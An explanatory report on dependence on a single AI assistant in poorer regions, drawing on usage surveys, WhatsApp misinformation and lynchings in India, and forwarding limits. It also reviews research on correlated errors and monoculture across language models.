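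People who use chatbots for news also tend to have many other sources. Weekly use was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who look at the news once a day. This supports the sceptics, at least for now. The growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms. Weekly use also varied by age, from 17% in the youngest group to 5% in the oldest.

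Many users do not check the answers against the original reports. In the 27 countries where the Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source. The figure was 8% in South Korea and 1% in the UK. People are unreliable at reporting their own habits and may overstate how often they check. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trusted news from them, compared with 17% of those who don't.

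The survey has two limits as evidence about poorer regions. It asks about news, and a farmer would probably not count a question about treating maize disease as news. It is also online, so it presumably misses anyone whose data plan covers only WhatsApp. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of that group in Africa or India, although one provider's share of attention is likely to be highest there.

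### Whether people switch

DeepSeek's first year shows that people readily try a new assistant but seldom keep using it if they already have a good one. Within days of its launch in January 2025, its app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, but its use in North America was still low at the end of the year. Uptake was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where Microsoft thinks other assistants already met people's needs. In China, where ChatGPT is unavailable, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 8% to 20% within months of the launch.

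Better models helped raise AI use in South Korea. The free version of ChatGPT once scored 16 on the national university entrance exam. GPT-4o, which OpenAI made available to all users in April 2025, scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100 that August. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 26% to 31% in the second half of 2025, though Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon images. A provider that neglects a language could therefore lose its users to a competitor that does not, if they have access to that competitor.

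Research on search engines suggests that defaults keep people from switching more than the effort of switching does. In an experiment with American computer users by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But a third of those paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it, and when the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back. If people treat assistants the same way, adding rivals to WhatsApp may change little while Meta AI stays in the search bar.

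The only direct evidence on preinstalled assistants is weak. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek's share was often higher where it was the default chatbot on widely sold Chinese phones, such as Huawei's. But DeepSeek is also free, and it did best in countries where American services face restrictions, so the phones may not be the cause. Microsoft's data comes from computers, so a phone default could affect it only indirectly, for example if people who first used DeepSeek on their phones later opened it on a work computer. Comparing owners of Huawei and other phones in the same country would be a better test.

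Bans and outages show what people do when an assistant disappears. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. Those programmers had full internet access and the skills to get around the block, but Zimbabweans on WhatsApp-only data bundles had no such option when ChatGPT left the app.

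A competing assistant is not always a backup either, because both assistants may rely on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time.

There is little evidence on how many people regularly use more than one assistant, especially in poorer countries. Usage shares don't measure this. ChatGPT and Gemini might each have half of a country's visits if every user consulted both, or if half the users relied only on one and half only on the other. An error by one provider would pose a very different risk in each case.

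### Where one assistant is dominant

Under a strict definition, an assistant dominates a region if most assistant users there rely on it, it supplies a large part of what they learn, and they cannot easily switch to another. A reasonable threshold for "a large part" might be a quarter, well above News Corp's share in Prat's data. The table applies these conditions to the places with the best evidence.

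| Place or group | Do most assistant users rely on one? | Does it supply a quarter of what they learn? | Is it hard to switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek by Microsoft's count, but probably not with Doubao included | Unknown, probably not | Not between Chinese assistants |
| Belarus and Cuba | About half use DeepSeek | Unknown | Partly, because American services face restrictions |
| Russia | Not by Microsoft's count, which is based on limited data | Unknown | Partly, for the same reason |
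| Ethiopia, Uganda and Niger | Not DeepSeek, and there is no good figure for Meta AI | Unknown | Depends on the data plan |
| India | No, since ChatGPT and Gemini both have over 200 million users | Unknown | No |
| Zimbabweans on WhatsApp bundles | Yes, Meta AI | Unknown | Yes |

The second condition is about an assistant's users. If it were about the whole population, probably no country would meet it, because most people still don't use an assistant. No country clearly meets all three conditions, and the countries with the most striking percentages mostly look dominated because DeepSeek leads a small market or because Microsoft left out a large rival.

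People on WhatsApp bundles come closest to depending on one assistant, but Microsoft's method is least able to count them. They meet two of the conditions almost by definition, but whether they meet the third is uncertain, since some may never ask Meta AI anything. Zimbabwe's telecoms regulator already counts active data subscriptions. It could ask operators how many of those are for WhatsApp data only, then survey a sample of these customers in person about where they last looked for medical advice or a market price.

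## How false stories spread on WhatsApp and what slowed them

False stories on WhatsApp are among the best-documented harms from a service that many people depend on for information. Someone whose mobile data bundle covers only WhatsApp cannot easily look up whether a story is true, just as they cannot easily check an AI assistant's wrong answer.

### How a false story travels

People spread WhatsApp messages by forwarding them, which takes a couple of taps. The forwarded copy has no link to whoever made it and arrives under the name of the friend or relative who passed it on. For *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji and Bhat ran focus groups in four large Indian states in 2019. Participants repeatedly said that the sender was one of the main things they considered before forwarding a message. They accepted even implausible messages from senders they trusted, and some who doubted a message did not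 report it, out of respect for the sender.

In 2019 one sender could reach up to 256 members at once through a WhatsApp group. Most groups are private, but anyone with an invitation link can join a public one. A person who belongs to both a political party's public group and a family group can carry a story from one to the other. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 58% of Brazilian users belonged to groups with people they did not know.

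WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, so it cannot delete a false one or add a warning that every later reader sees, as a moderator can on a public page. A correction reaches the people who saw the rumour only if somebody forwards it through the same groups.

### The killings in India

The deadliest rumours were about child abduction. In 2017 a hoax spread in eastern India that strangers were sedating and abducting children, and mobs in the state of Jharkhand killed six men, according to Chitravanshi's *When fake news sparks violence* (2018). The next year the rumour reached many other states. BOOM's *Child-Lifting Rumours* (2018), an analysis by IndiaSpend's data journalists, counts 69 attacks between January 2017 and 5 July 2018, in which mobs killed 33 people and injured at least 99. Eight of the attacks happened in 2017 and the rest in about six months of 2018. No evidence of abduction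 emerged in any of them.

IndiaSpend relied on English-language news reports, and no official body kept a tally, according to the Pulitzer Center. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* used a stricter method, counting a death only when several reputable outlets had reported it. It still found 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years, and 20 of those incidents were between April and July 2018.

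One of the rumours began with an edited video. A child welfare group in Karachi, Pakistan, had filmed a man on a motorbike snatching a child from the street and then bringing the child back, with a sign warning how quickly a kidnapping can happen. In June 2018 a version without the ending circulated in India with messages claiming that it showed a crime in Bangalore, and mobs killed an estimated ten people, according to the BBC. In Assam, villagers killed two men from Guwahati who had stopped to ask for directions. On 1 July a mob in Maharashtra killed five men after doctored videos spread there, according to Global Voices (2018).

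Official denials were slow and sometimes dangerous to deliver. In Tripura, a mob killed a man whom the state government had hired to travel between villages with a loudspeaker and deny the rumours. The government also shut down the internet in the area, which blocked both rumours and corrections.

### How much of the violence WhatsApp caused

The attacks became known as the "WhatsApp lynchings", but researchers disagree about how much WhatsApp contributed. IndiaSpend linked 77% of the attacks to false stories on social media, but news reports named WhatsApp in only 19 of the 69 cases. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a similar breakdown, with 24 cases attributed to WhatsApp, 34 to social media in general and 16 to neither. Reporters and police may have used "WhatsApp" and "social media" loosely, so the app's share could be higher or lower.

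Some Indian experts put more weight on policing and politics. Swaraj Barooah of the Centre for Internet and Society asked when vigilante justice had become normal, since a mob would have no right to kill even real kidnappers. The psychologist Upneet Lalli thought the attacks showed that people had lost faith in the police and the courts. The criminologist Vijay Raghavan blamed people who exploited old hostilities, and said the state was complicit when it failed to act.

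Banaji and Bhat also concluded that commentators had overestimated the role of technology and underestimated television news, ministers' speeches and local conditions. WhatsApp funded their research through a grant programme, but they urged the company to do much more. Their evidence on prejudice is strongest for attacks in which mobs accused Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system) of killing or smuggling cows. With the child-abduction rumours, they found that people acted out of a general mistrust of strangers and strong trust in the group that had sent the message.

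The victims' identities support this distinction. Muslims made up 88% of the people killed in cow-related violence, according to IndiaSpend. Reports gave the religion of 17 people killed over child-abduction rumours, of whom 14 were Hindu and three were Muslim. The messages therefore probably mattered more in the abduction cases, where attackers and victims often had no existing conflict.

But WhatsApp alone cannot explain the killings. It had about 200 million users in India, and the rumours presumably reached millions of people who harmed nobody. Most plausibly, the app largely determined how fast and how far a story spread, while local fear and weak policing had more influence on where it led to killings.

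### Brazil's 2018 election

In Brazil the main worry was that false stories would change votes. Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in October 2018 after a campaign in which his supporters used WhatsApp heavily. Melo and colleagues followed 414 public political groups from mid-August to the beginning of November and collected 258,000 different images. A fact-checking agency examined 61 of the most widely shared images from such groups and found that only 10% were true. Another fact-checking organisation, Aos Fatos, asked WhatsApp users for help, and more than 6,000 of them sent in over 700 false or misleading posts, according to Noema's *Did WhatsApp help Bolsonaro win the Brazilian presidency?*

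Ten days before the final vote, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that businesses were paying for bulk messages against the party of Bolsonaro's opponent, Fernando Haddad. Such payments would have been illegal campaign funding. Bolsonaro denied any involvement. In 2021 Brazil's electoral court unanimously rejected an attempt to remove him over the messages, citing a lack of evidence.

The collections of false posts show what circulated, but not whether it changed anyone's vote. People who join a political group have often chosen a side already. Bolsonaro won by almost 11 million votes, so false stories would have had to move more than five million people from Haddad to him to decide the result. The stories may have done other damage that would not show up in an election result, such as weakening trust in Brazil's voting machines.

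### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp could not read messages to find and remove false ones, so it made all messages harder to forward. In July 2018, within weeks of the worst killings, it began testing a limit in India on forwarding to more than five chats at a time and removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In January 2019 it cut the worldwide limit from 20 chats to five, according to DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019). Since April 2020, users have been able to send a message labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time.

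According to Facebook's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020), the earlier limits reduced total forwarding by 25% worldwide. WhatsApp also reported that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% two weeks after the one-chat rule began, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures measure forwarding in general, not the spread of false stories. The 70% may also overstate the rule's effect, because forwarding had been unusually high at the start of the pandemic and might have fallen somewhat anyway.

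A lower forwarding limit can slow a story without stopping it. Suppose every group has 100 members, 1% of them forward a message, and each sends it to as many new groups as the limit allows. With a limit of 20 chats, the fourth round of forwarding reaches 160,000 groups. With a limit of five, it reaches 625. With a limit of one, each round reaches only one new group and the story soon dies out. But if a message is so alarming that 3% of members forward it, the number of new groups triples each round even with a limit of one. Real groups share members, so real stories run out of new people sooner.

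Melo and colleagues tested the five-chat limit in a more realistic simulation, before the one-chat rule existed. They built a network from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linking two groups whenever they shared a member. They modeled a false story as an infection that starts when one random user posts it. Everyone in the chosen groups is exposed, and each exposed person has a fixed chance of passing it on. The five-chat limit slowed the story by up to a hundred times compared with the original limit of 256, but a highly viral story still reached almost everyone. When the researchers used the timing of real images from India, about 60% of users had seen the story within 200 minutes. Automated accounts had posted some of those images, so ordinary people would probably spread a story more slowly.

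False stories still travelled further than other viral messages after all the limits were in place. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) analysed 5.2 million messages sent from October 2023 to June 2024 in 5,953 groups, which 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had agreed to share. A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 items labelled "forwarded many times" from the first three months and judged 401, about a fifth, to be misinformation.

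The researchers could see when an item appeared in each group but not who had brought it there, so they estimated its path from the timing. On average, a false item spread from each group to 3.68 others, over 4.86 rounds. For harmless viral items, the figures were 3.47 groups and 4.77 rounds. Because these small differences compound, a story that spread at exactly those average rates would reach about 770 groups if false and about 530 if harmless. The estimates are rough because the researchers had data from only about 2% of the groups in the area. They also had no messages from before the limits, so their results cannot show how much the limits helped.

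### Fact-checks inside WhatsApp

Fact-checkers have tried to reach people on WhatsApp itself. During India's 2019 election, the organisation PROTO ran a tipline, a number on the app to which anyone could send a suspicious message. It received about 89,000 texts and 49,000 images, according to *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021). A tipline also lets fact-checkers see some of the messages that encryption hides from them. But Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that people in Brazilian and Indian public groups kept sharing false items after well-known fact-checkers had debunked them. They proposed that WhatsApp flag such items while preserving encryption.

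The longest test of fact-checks on WhatsApp took place in South Africa. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check worked with academic researchers, who recruited 8,947 people through Facebook advertisements between October 2020 and September 2021. For six months, Africa Check sent most of the participants three fact-checks every two weeks, either as one-sentence summaries with links or as a podcast of four to eight minutes. A control group received nothing. Most of those who got fact-checks could also earn money by answering monthly quizzes about them. About half of the participants completed the final survey.

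Participants who were given paid quizzes remembered the fact-checks, and their chance of correctly answering a question about a recent one rose from 40% to 50%. They also became slightly better at judging stories that Africa Check had never covered, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person past only about 2% of the others. Their scepticism of well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations. They did not change where they got their news or try harder to verify it.

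The short texts worked at least as well as the podcasts, even though participants opened only about 11% of the links. Each text included the verdict, so participants could learn it without using data to open the link. But people whose quizzes were about popular culture rather than the fact-checks paid much less attention to the fact-checks and improved little. The participants were young, mostly urban and well educated, so the results may not hold for older or rural users.

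### Paying people to use WhatsApp less

Another way to measure WhatsApp's influence is to reduce people's use of it and see what they believe afterwards. *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation* (2024), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes an experiment before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers paid users to turn off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio and to avoid opening any. One group did this for three weeks and the control group for only three days. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) reports that 773 people enrolled and that the researchers checked their compliance with weekly screenshots.

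A few days after the vote, the three-week group recalled seeing fewer false stories, by 0.38 standard deviations, which is enough to move an average person below about 65% of the others. They also saw less true news, though the drop was smaller. They were no less polarised and, on average, no better at telling false stories from true ones. However, people who normally received political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received it became worse.

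*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 2,220 people in a larger study, held during the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. For four weeks, some participants avoided media as in the earlier experiment, and others limited WhatsApp to five minutes a day (Ventura's earlier account of the design says ten). Participants could earn US$15 for surveys and screenshots, and US$45 more for keeping to the restrictions. They saw fewer false stories and less news, but their judgement of what was true and their political attitudes did not change. They felt happier and less anxious, and spent more time on offline activities.

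The two studies are fairly strong evidence that a few weeks of false stories on WhatsApp do little to change the average voter's beliefs. They are much weaker evidence about the killings in India, because a rumour can convince 50 people in one village without changing the average belief of a whole state, and no survey of 2,000 people would detect that. A few weeks of reduced use also could not undo years of exposure, and volunteers who agree to give up WhatsApp videos for money may be less attached to what they see there.

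### How an assistant's errors differ

An assistant's wrong answer can spread without anyone passing it on, because each person who asks gets it directly. Limits on forwarding would therefore not help. The answer's reach depends on how many people ask and how often the model repeats the mistake. If a million people asked one assistant about a child's fever in a month and 2% of the answers were dangerous, 20,000 families would get bad advice. On WhatsApp, alarming messages reach more people than dull ones, but an assistant's alarming answers would not necessarily do so.

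An assistant's errors are easier to correct than a false story on WhatsApp, because the provider can fix all later answers at once. To correct the Karachi video, fact-checkers had to reach the groups that had received it, most of which were private. But fixing later answers will not help a parent who has already received a wrong one, unless the provider contacts everyone who received it.

The provider has to find an assistant's mistake before correcting it, and outsiders have more trouble finding these mistakes than finding rumours. A viral image circulates in thousands of identical copies, and users can send one to a fact-checker, but an assistant gives a wrong answer privately and may word it differently for the next person who asks. Tiplines could help by inviting people to send in assistants' answers as well as forwarded messages.

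A user can also forward an assistant's answer to a family group, where it becomes an ordinary WhatsApp message. Relatives may trust it because they trust the sender, and the assistant's provider cannot correct the forwarded copy.

### Assistants as rumour checkers

An assistant inside WhatsApp could also help people check rumours. It can reply within seconds and, like the short South African texts, give the verdict in the message itself, so people on a WhatsApp bundle need not open a link. They can also ask it privately, without the embarrassment of contradicting an older relative in front of the family. These advantages are inferences from how people use WhatsApp, since nobody seems to have published a trial of an assistant as a rumour checker among people with limited data.

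In 2025 Perplexity promoted its WhatsApp number as a way to check forwarded messages. Meta's new terms ruled that out in countries like Zimbabwe, though they would probably allow a narrower service such as Fátima, a chatbot from Aos Fatos that answers questions using the organisation's own fact-checks.

Most of the evidence on how people use AI assistants to check facts comes from the social network X, where users can tag an assistant under any post and everyone can read the reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity there between February and September 2025. The two assistants gave the same verdict about half the time and directly contradicted each other in about one case in seven. In a sample of 100 posts, each agreed with professional fact-checkers a little over half the time, but the fact-checkers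 agreed with one another in only 64% of cases. Newer models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what assistants can do now.

Checking a story is hardest in the first hours of a crisis, when reliable reports are scarce. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's DFRLab found that Grok gave conflicting answers about the same AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, sometimes within minutes. Other users could compare the replies on X, but two people who received conflicting answers on WhatsApp would not know it unless they talked to each other.

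Assistants can also change minds. In an experiment published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, much more than after the South African fact-checks, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants were in a study and the conversation was designed to persuade them, whereas a WhatsApp user who asks a quick question may get a sentence or two.

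Better tests would use messages that people really forward. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) provides a set of WhatsApp messages about vaccines that experts have labelled. But even an assistant that did well on such a test would usually check a message only when someone asked it to, and people may not ask. In South Africa, few people paid attention to free fact-checks unless they could earn money from them. The villagers in Assam who killed two strangers believed the warnings they had received, so they would have had little reason to ask an assistant about them.

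## What happens to errors when everyone asks the same model

An assistant that people use to check rumours can itself be wrong. Rival assistants would also make mistakes, but adding them would change how many people get a wrong answer at the same time, and whether anyone can notice the error by comparing answers.

### The basic case

Suppose 1,000 parents ask whether a child with diarrhoea should keep drinking (the correct answer is yes), and every source is wrong on 10% of such questions, a figure used only for illustration. If all the parents ask one source, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does, so the expected number who get bad advice is 100. If they divide evenly among ten sources that err independently, the expected number is still 100. But the chance that all 1,000 get bad advice falls to one in ten billion, while the chance that at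 least some do rises from 10% to 65%.

A monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same model for the same kind of question, misleads no more people on average than a mix of equally accurate models would, but its errors affect many people at once. For many health questions this makes little difference to the total harm, though it matters when mistakes compound. A clinic can treat 100 dehydrated children more easily than 1,000, and if every farmer in a district plants the same unsuitable seed, nobody nearby has a harvest to sell. However, a clinic that sees 1,000 cases is more likely to look for a common cause.

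Having several sources helps more when people compare them. If a parent asks a yes-or-no question of two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong 1% of the time. They will disagree 18% of the time, and the parent will then know to ask a nurse. With three such sources and a majority vote, the parent gets the wrong answer only if at least two are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.7% for exactly two, plus 0.1% for all three). A parent who relies on one assistant gets the wrong answer 10% of the time.

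### Different assistants often make the same mistakes

The 2.8% figure depends on the sources erring independently, and assistants that learned from much the same text probably don't. When different sources make mistakes on the same questions, their errors are correlated, and asking a second source helps less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Stanford's HELM collection covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

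"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" reports how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In the Hugging Face collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better assistants may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

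When two models give the same wrong answer, they seem to confirm each other, and the user gets no warning, as they would if the answers differed. The study probably overstates how often wrong answers match in ordinary conversation, because a multiple-choice question leaves few ways to be wrong. It also used exam questions in English rather than practical questions about subjects such as fevers or fertiliser. Because it looked only at questions that both models got wrong, it does not show how common those questions are.

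Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for that. If two sources have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is how often two independent sources would both be wrong by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. For two sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × ρ.

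The table applies it to two measured correlations. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.26 between models from different families, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The last column assumes that the three sources give the same answer on a share of questions equal to the correlation and make errors independently on the rest.

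| Correlation between errors | Both of two sources wrong | One source's mistakes that a second exposes | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% | 2.8% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% | 4.7% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% | 5.6% |
| 1 (the same errors) | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, asking three similar assistants still cuts the error rate by nearly half. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlation between pairs of assistants does not determine how often larger groups fail together. With a correlation of 0.39, the majority of three could be wrong from 4.5% to 13.5% of the time. The upper figure, which is worse than asking one assistant, would occur only if two assistants sometimes failed together but all three never did.

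Checking a model against one from a different company does not always catch more errors than checking it against one from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. A regulator deciding which assistants operators should zero-rate would therefore do better to test the assistants' accuracy than to count the companies behind them.

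A regulator could also directly test how similar the assistants are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that compares models' replies to unrelated prompts and needs no answer key.

### How much several opinions are worth

The classic argument for asking many sources is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added and approaches certainty. Kohli tested how far this holds for language models by having nine of them judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

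Kohli then used the correlation to calculate how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to. For *k* models with an average correlation of φ, the number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

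Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the test probably understates how well models do on plain facts. But human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. A family that replaces a nurse, a neighbour and a radio programme with three assistants may get less independent advice, even though it still has three sources. This is an inference from a test about sentences, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for health advice.

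Chen measured how often every model fails the same question, making a second opinion from another model useless. All 67 models tested, which came from 21 providers and included the leading ones of June 2026, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Voting among the models or picking the best answer to each question therefore could not have scored above 94.8%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would also be counted as a failure by every model. The rate was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Combining models seldom gave better results than using the best one alone.

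### Measuring agreement depends on the baseline

Two students who both fail the hardest exam questions have not necessarily copied from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* defined chance agreement as random picks among wrong options, which ignores the possibility that some questions are hard for almost everyone, or that some wrong options tempt almost everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the earlier paper, returned to the same two sources that paper used.

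Differences in question difficulty can make models' errors correlate. Suppose four fifths of questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and one fifth are hard, with an error rate of 46%. The overall error rate is 10%. Two models that err independently within each group would both be wrong on 4.2% of all questions, more than four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all questions. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.36, almost the same as in Kohli's panel, even though the models did not influence each other or share training.

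Jo and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, then checked how much agreement remained after accounting for both. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

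Their other experiment points the opposite way. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the models studied are most alike. They could not determine whether the HELM models are a monoculture, but they concluded that some monoculture exists in the Hugging Face collection, which has more varied developers, because its models clustered by developer.

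When two assistants are wrong on the same question, the second opinion fails a parent with a sick child whether the question was hard or the training was similar. The choice of baseline therefore makes no difference to the parent, but it matters to a government deciding what to pay for. If the cause is shared training, an assistant trained on other text could catch the mistakes. If the cause is difficulty, a new assistant would probably make them too, and the money would do more good spent on a clinic's telephone line.

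### One assistant can give different answers

One assistant's replies differ from user to user because of chance and wording. Druck and Smith (*RAG Collapse*, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, giving it the same six web pages each time, and got ten different answers. Some names appeared in all ten and others in only two. Gorecki and Hardt (*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four wordings of each prompt, and found that rewording alone changed some of a model's predictions.

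Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) report in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* that a model's answers cover a narrower range than its training text. For example, a model may write only favourable reviews of a book that divided its readers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report similarly uniform answers to open-ended questions in *Artificial Hivemind*. Druck and Smith left factual questions out of their tests because the answers hardly vary.

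An assistant with a 10% error rate might always be wrong on the same one question in ten, in which case asking again is useless. Or it might be wrong one time in ten on every question, in which case asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut the rate to 2.8%, as would asking three independent sources with the same error rate. Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. Chen found that combining different models of about equal accuracy worked better than asking one model repeatedly, which suggests that some of a model's errors persist when it is asked again.

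Someone whose data bundle reaches only Meta AI can still check an answer by asking about a claim and its opposite. One dataset in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, for example, contains the statements that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and the user can see this without knowing the right answer. In written answers, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. It missed the rest because the models also rejected the true opposite, so they did not contradict themselves.

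Random variation also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer in 5% of its replies to a common question. A health ministry that asks once has a 95% chance of missing it, and one that asks 20 times still has a 36% chance. Testing an assistant properly therefore means asking each question many times and in the words people use.

### The case against monoculture

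Most of the theory comes from research on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. Under plausible assumptions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if each firm had used its own. This can happen because two independent rankings together contain more information than the shared ranking, even though the shared one is more accurate than either.

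Other critics warned that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it scores badly may find no work anywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Kim and colleagues tested this concern in a simulation with real CVs and 20 language models, where each employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers' choices had been independent of one another, about 0.3% would have got none.

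The philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan, who helped write the 2021 model, argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the common objections to algorithmic monoculture fail. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be out of work whether employers use one algorithm or many. More interviews help an applicant little if they don't lead to a job. A single algorithm might be biased against some group, but many algorithms can also leave a group without work, and discrimination by a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove.

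They also examine whether a monoculture limits people's control over their own prospects. One shared algorithm gives applicants a single target to manipulate, but with many algorithms, an applicant can focus on manipulating the one that matters most. They conclude that these considerations don't clearly favour either side.

Hedden and Raghavan take the informational objection more seriously. Many independent algorithms together do better than a single algorithm that is no better than each of them. But a company could combine the many into one. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates whose true values they could only estimate with some error. A single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates. Firms using separate estimates did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building the combined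 algorithm may be impractical.

Hedden and Raghavan's remaining worry is that a monoculture stops people from discovering better options. Suppose everyone repeatedly chooses between two options by picking whichever has the better record so far. If the better option happens to start badly, everyone may abandon it and never find out. Separate groups that don't share records are unlikely to all see the same bad start, so some of them will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to miss the better option than several groups with separate records. In practice, big platforms reduce this risk by deliberately trying uncertain options, and people who ignore recommendations reduce it too.

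### How far the argument applies to public information

Hedden and Raghavan focus on hiring, where the number of jobs is limited. There is no limit on how many people can receive the same answer about a fever, so everyone who asks can get a wrong one. Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion therefore doesn't apply to medical answers. They acknowledge the difference with the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine to later research.

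The informational objection applies well here, under the same condition. If three independent assistants are each wrong 10% of the time, a single assistant beats their majority vote only if it is wrong less than 2.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, that threshold rises to 5.6% under the table's assumptions. Most people won't ask three assistants about anything, so for them a single assistant is better if it is more accurate than the one they would otherwise have used. The comparison must also use error rates in the user's own language, which may be far higher than in English.

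A provider such as Meta could try to build the combined system by having several models answer each health question and flagging disagreements. Kohli's and Chen's results suggest that the gain from combining existing models would be modest, and combining them would make every answer more expensive. Any combination of models would still lack what a local nurse knows about this week's water supply.

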